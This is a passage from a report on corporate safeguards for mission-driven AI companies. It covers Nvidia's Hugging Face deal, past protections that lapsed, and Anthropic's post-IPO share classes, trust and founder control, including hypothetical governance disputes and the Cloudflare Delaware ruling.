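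Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep this promise, because developers could leave a site that favoured one chipmaker. But it could favour its own products without excluding anyone, for example by making its chips the default or the easiest to set up. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that Nvidia will also see which models and datasets are becoming popular. Huang's promise does not mention how Nvidia may use that information.

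The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such control would make it harder for developers to leave and give Nvidia less reason to stay neutral.

### Why some protections lasted longer

| Protection | Began | What happened | Time in effect |
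|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | 2000 | Magnum removed its independent directors by January 2026 | 25 years |
| DeepMind's ban on military use | 2014 | Google allegedly sold DeepMind's AI to militaries by 2024; the Pentagon openly used Gemini from December 2025 | 10 to 12 years |
| Google's pledge on weapons | 2018 | Google removed it in February 2025 | Under 7 years |
| Inflection's PBC status | 2022 | Most staff left for Microsoft in March 2024 | About 2 years in practice |
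| xAI's PBC status | 2023 | xAI dropped it by May 2024 | About 14 months |

The Ben & Jerry's board lasted longest, but its first two decades were fairly easy because campaigning was part of the brand and probably helped sell ice cream. After the board's position on Israel began to cost Unilever money in July 2021, the independent directors lasted only about four and a half years.

A contract is useful only if somebody is in a position to enforce it against the new owner, and Ben & Jerry's directors were still better placed to do that than DeepMind's founders. The founders became Google employees, so they would have had to sue their own employer over a contract that nobody else could read. Ben & Jerry's directors did not work for Unilever and sued it twice. They also had the authority to apply the social mission to disputes that nobody had foreseen in 2000, which a fixed list of banned uses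 cannot cover. They became vulnerable when the parent company claimed the right to decide who was eligible to serve on the board.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status was the least effective safeguard in these cases. It could not keep Inflection's staff from leaving or stop xAI's controlling owner from giving up the status. Google's public pledge had no legal force, yet it lasted longer than either company's PBC status, probably because employees had fought for it and would notice if Google broke it.

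Founders have the most power to demand an outside enforcer before they sign. Hugging Face's founders have already agreed to sell, but Nvidia does not expect to complete the purchase until the first half of 2027. Until then, the Justice Department could seek to make Huang's promise a binding condition of the deal, although nothing so far suggests that it will.

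## Anthropic's arrangements for control after its founders leave

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders decided who would control the company after them. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, sought most of their independence only after selling their company, when they had little bargaining power left. Anthropic's plan lets an independent trust choose most of the directors, and gives the seven co-founders a majority of the general shareholder vote until most of them have left. Few of these rules have been tested in a real dispute, so the case for them rests mainly on their design.

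### The trust and its directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board picked the first five in 2023. The pseudonymous writer loops explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust agreement and a related voting agreement were still unpublished in early October 2026, and they may contain further rules about who can serve or which directors the trust must elect.

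The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which carries the right to elect and remove directors. In 2023 Anthropic planned to phase in this right as time passed and the company raised money, so that the trust would choose a majority of the board within four years. The trust can now elect four of the seven directors.

The trust did not fill all four of its board seats until April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its other directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Jay Kreps, a software executive. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October.

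The vacancy ended the trust's majority, since only three of the six remaining directors came from the trust. Under the certificate then in force, loops notes, the chief executive could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could therefore have won a vote against all of the trust's directors with the support of his sister Daniela and the investors' director.

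The trust has also been slow to replace its own members. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024. No new trustee joined until June 2025, so the trust had three trustees instead of the intended five for more than a year.

Four trustees were in office and a fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in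 October.

### Five classes of shares

The prospectus divides Anthropic's stock into five classes. This table combines details from Lichtenberg, Financial Express and Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other holders | General matters, with one vote a share and at most 49.9% in total | Yes | No end date |
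| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No | When Class F ends |
| F | Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No | After fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes | Becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No | No end date |

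The founders need the Class F share because they own little of the company. Amodei has one of the smallest stakes of any founder-CEO to take a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company. If they give away 80% of those shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% of Anthropic but still cast 50.1% of the general vote. New share issues cannot dilute their share of the vote.

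Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can control it, as Protos points out. If the founders don't reach a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. A yes-or-no question will always produce a majority if all seven vote. If one founder left, the other six could split three to three, and the Class A holders would then decide.

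The Class F share was a late addition. Anthropic confidentially submitted its first draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026) compares the seven drafts and finds that the first had no founders' share and left control with the trust. The founders therefore gave themselves this power in the year of the listing, more than five years after they started the company.

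The employees' Class E votes are more unusual because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic allots them almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. The votes therefore go mostly to staff who have given up part of their own financial interest in the share price. That may select for commitment to the mission, though a generous employee could still favour a risky release.

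### When the founders' control ends

The founders' majority has no fixed expiry date and depends on how many of them remain in Founder LLC. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a founder can lose their place by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. However, according to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say.

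OpenAI's founders left at about 14% a year. If Anthropic's seven founders left at that rate from now on, there would be about a 41% chance that fewer than three remained in 2032. At 5% a year, the chance would be about 2% in 2032 and roughly two-thirds by 2050. None of the seven has left in nearly six years, which favours the lower rate. But the founders are close colleagues, so they might leave together.

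The Straits Times reports that, under a September draft, the share starts to expire when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain. If the final rules also count successors, the founders could keep the share from expiring by choosing people to replace them. Control would then pass to those successors, which could preserve the founders' values for longer but would also delay any outside check on their judgment.

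When the Class F share ends, employees also lose their Class E votes, and Class A shareholders decide general matters. KSL reports that the board then becomes staggered, with directors split into three groups. In a typical staggered board, only one group is up for election each year, so an outsider who wins every vote still needs at least two annual meetings to replace most of the directors. The trust keeps its Class T share throughout.

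### How the trust could be removed

Accounts differ on whether stockholders can still change the trust without the trustees' consent, as its 2023 design allowed. loops found no way for them to do so in the certificate that applied just before the listing. It required the trust's consent, as well as supermajorities of several classes, to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. loops inferred that any method of dissolving the trust without its consent had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

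Other reports give a threshold of 85% of the voting power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. His account is a better guide to the listed company than the older certificate, because the founders' and employees' special shares were created for the listing.

The 85% threshold and Mowshowitz's reading can both be right. If the threshold applies to the general vote, the founders start with 50.1% and need another 34.9%, which is about 70% of all Class A votes. Public investors could not reach 85% without the founders, but the founders could reach it with enough support from public investors. If Class E votes also count in such a decision, the founders might reach it with employees' votes and no outside investors, depending on how much weight the Class E votes carry.

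On this reading, the founders are both the trust's main protection and the main threat to it. Nobody can remove the trust while they support it, but they start with more than half of the votes they would need to remove it themselves. If the 85% rule outlasts the Class F share, the full 85% would have to come from Class A. Holders of just over 15% of the votes could then save the trust if they cared enough to vote.

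### A dispute over a risky release

Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model that could help criminals break into computer systems. The founders think its safeguards are good enough, but the trustees do not.

Executives can act unless the board stops them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can give advice, and the company's safety policy lets them request an outside review of the company's risk report. The certificate in force before the listing also required Anthropic to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model, as distinct from selling customers access to it.

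The trustees' strongest option is to persuade the four directors they elect. NDTV Profit notes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but a majority of the board can. If the trustees persuade all four, the four can delay the release by four votes to three and replace Amodei if he refuses.

If one of the four sides with the founders, the release goes ahead. The trust can remove that director but would then need to find a replacement quickly, because an empty seat would leave the board tied three to three. The new director must use their own judgment and might agree with the founders after reading the evidence.

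The founders cannot remove the trust's directors, since the Class F share carries no vote on them. They can try to overrule the trust with the employees' support, or threaten to resign. If another company offered jobs to Anthropic's staff, the trustees could face a revolt like the one that returned Sam Altman to OpenAI in 2023.

The trust therefore has a good chance of winning a dispute that lasts for months, but a poor one if a model's release is only days away. Although Anthropic can later withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, doing so would not undo an attack already carried out with it.

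### A change of course after four founders have left

Suppose it is 2032 and four founders have left. A group of investment funds has bought most of the Class A shares and wants Anthropic to drop the limits on military use that the company defended against the Pentagon.

At this point the funds cannot win a general vote that the founders oppose. Three founders are enough to keep the Class F share in existence, and any two of them can decide how to vote it.

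| Founders left in Founder LLC | Founders needed to control 50.1% of the vote |
|---|---|
| 7 or 6 | 4 |
| 5 or 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer | The share ends after 90 days |

As founders leave, power therefore becomes concentrated in those who remain. If three remained, two of them could outvote all other shareholders on a general matter, including the choice of the three directors the trust does not elect. If one founder abstained and the other two disagreed, the funds' Class A votes would decide the outcome.

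If a fifth founder leaves and nobody takes that founder's place within 90 days, the Class F and Class E shares end, and the funds' majority of Class A becomes a majority of the general vote. The funds could strengthen that majority by buying Class N shares from Amazon or Google, because those shares gain votes when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

The funds could then start winning the three board seats that the trust does not fill. If each group of the staggered board included one of these seats, the funds would need three annual elections to win them all. Even then, they would hold only three of the seven seats. They also could not end Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation on their own, because Delaware law requires the board to approve a change to a company's certificate before stockholders vote on it.

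The trust would be the last obstacle for the funds, which would need either the supermajority required to remove it or the support of the trustees or the trust's directors. A falling share price could help the funds win that support, since Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. The trustees would have no shares to lose, but they might no longer include anyone who had worked with the founders.

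The limits on military use are also easier to drop than the trust. Neither limit is in the certificate of incorporation, so a new chief executive could abandon both without a shareholder vote if the board did not object. Anthropic's structure determines who will make such a decision in 2032 without requiring them to keep the limits.

### The case for the design

Anthropic says in the prospectus that its seven co-founders, who have worked together for many years, are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company argues that its structure lets them resist pressure for quick returns, and it points to revenue they have already given up. For example, The Straits Times quotes the company as saying that it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. That choice also made business sense while computing power was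 scarce.

The arrangement spreads power more widely than is usual among founder-controlled technology companies. Elon Musk alone dominates the vote at SpaceX, whereas Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him and cannot choose most of the board. Anthropic says the model has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. It warns that the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger, a takeover offer or an attempt by shareholders to remove directors, though someone who wants the mission to last would see those obstacles as advantages.

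During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, assured them it could not. His assurance had some basis, because before the listing Anthropic's investors elected a director, while OpenAI's investors had none. Investors have since lost that seat, because the founders' 50.1% of the vote now decides every seat the trust does not fill. A board majority chosen by the trust could still dismiss the chief executive, and the employees could still walk out.

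The trust's separation from the company is a clearer strength. None of Anthropic's four trustees sits on the company's board, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. Anthropic's trustees can therefore remove a director without any of them losing a board seat.

### The critics' case

Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members' backgrounds support this view. Anthropic says trustees should bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four in office in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. The trust's directors came mainly from running large businesses. They may be excellent at noticing when a chief executive is misleading them, but much less able to tell whether a safety test missed a dangerous ability.

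Anthropic could answer that the trustees' main task is to choose good directors, and that they can hire technical advisers. Bernanke also has relevant experience from leading the Federal Reserve, which has to make unpopular decisions under political pressure. But people who elect their own successors tend to choose people like themselves, so trustees with no AI safety researcher among them may find it hard to recognise that they need one.

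A more serious objection is that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help, because an independent trust would matter most in a dispute with the founders. Even if the founders never use this power, the trustees know about it and may avoid a dispute they expect to lose. Protos adds that public shareholders have to take the founders' fitness as stewards on faith, since shareholder votes cannot change it. The same is partly true of everyone else the company affects. If several founders changed their minds about safety together, as they did about the pledge to pause, the rules would protect their new opinion as much as the old one.

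Anthropic's contracts could also limit what any of these people can do. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He also quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the draft prospectus that put its cloud agreements at about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which cannot be cancelled. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion even if it does not use the computers.

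Spread evenly, the $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. If the board stopped sales of the company's best model, Anthropic would still have to pay the $450 billion. Google and Amazon have almost no votes, but resource dependence theory predicts that they will have influence because they are suppliers the company cannot easily leave. Google also agreed to buy $30 billion of Anthropic's notes, according to The Legal 500.

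The pressure is not yet overwhelming, because Anthropic held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover those yearly payments for two to three years. It could afford a delay of several months, but a pause of several years would probably require it to renegotiate its contracts or raise more money. That would give suppliers and investors a way to bargain over the mission.

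### The listing and what public shareholders can change

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 18 November 2026 under the ticker ANT. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the listing was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's, and that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors.

Those investors bought a share of the company's profits but almost no control over it. According to the prospectus, Class A holders generally cannot affect a shareholder vote or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote". Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, which exempts it from some governance rules. Financial Express reports that Anthropic expects to use one of these exemptions, so not all members of its nominating committee will be independent. Its audit and pay committees consist entirely of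 independent directors.

Public shareholders can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay its staff. They can also decide a vote when the founders are deadlocked. Those with enough stock can sue directors for neglecting their balancing duty, though such a suit is hard to win. Selling and suing are more useful to shareholders who want higher profits than to those who want more caution, since investors who sell or sue have usually lost money.

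A month before the listing, a Delaware judge blocked a plan by Cloudflare, an internet security company, to preserve its founders' control. When Cloudflare went public in 2019, its founders held shares that carried ten votes each. The National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare* explains that Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn had 60% of the votes in 2021 but only 50.3% by June 2026, and would probably have lost their majority by December. The company's proposed share structure would have let them sell stock without losing control.

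A committee of three Cloudflare directors met 18 times over six months, with its own lawyers and bankers. But its members and the founders used a messaging service that automatically deleted their conversations, and the committee pursued only the structure that Prince had said he "loved". On 16 October the judge temporarily blocked the plan. *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* (Rutz, 2026) reports that he found a reasonable chance that stockholders could prove the committee had acted to appease the founders rather than to benefit the company.

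The ruling probably does not threaten Anthropic's Class F share. Cloudflare's founders tried to extend their control over people who had bought shares expecting that control to fade. Anthropic created its founders' share before it sold any stock to the public and described the consequences in its prospectus, so its new shareholders knew the terms when they bought. The Legal 500 likewise advises other founders to settle control before the first public sale.

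The ruling could matter if Anthropic's founders later tried to prolong their control, for example by reducing the number of founders needed to keep the Class F share alive from three to two. They would have a personal interest in the change, as Cloudflare's founders did. Under a 2025 Delaware law, a company can protect such a change from full court review of its fairness if independent directors or disinterested stockholders approve it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (2026) notes that the law also makes it harder to challenge the independence of a listed company's directors. The Cloudflare decision suggests that a court will still examine whether the directors who approved the change acted in good faith.

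This makes the end of the founders' control somewhat more credible, but the law is unsettled. *Del. Judge Backs Cloudflare Appeal Over Founder Control* (Rutz, 2026) reported on 5 November that the judge had supported an immediate appeal on whether the traditional test of good faith still applies. *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* (Rutz, 2026) reports that a similar case over Meta's plan for new nonvoting shares has a hearing in January.
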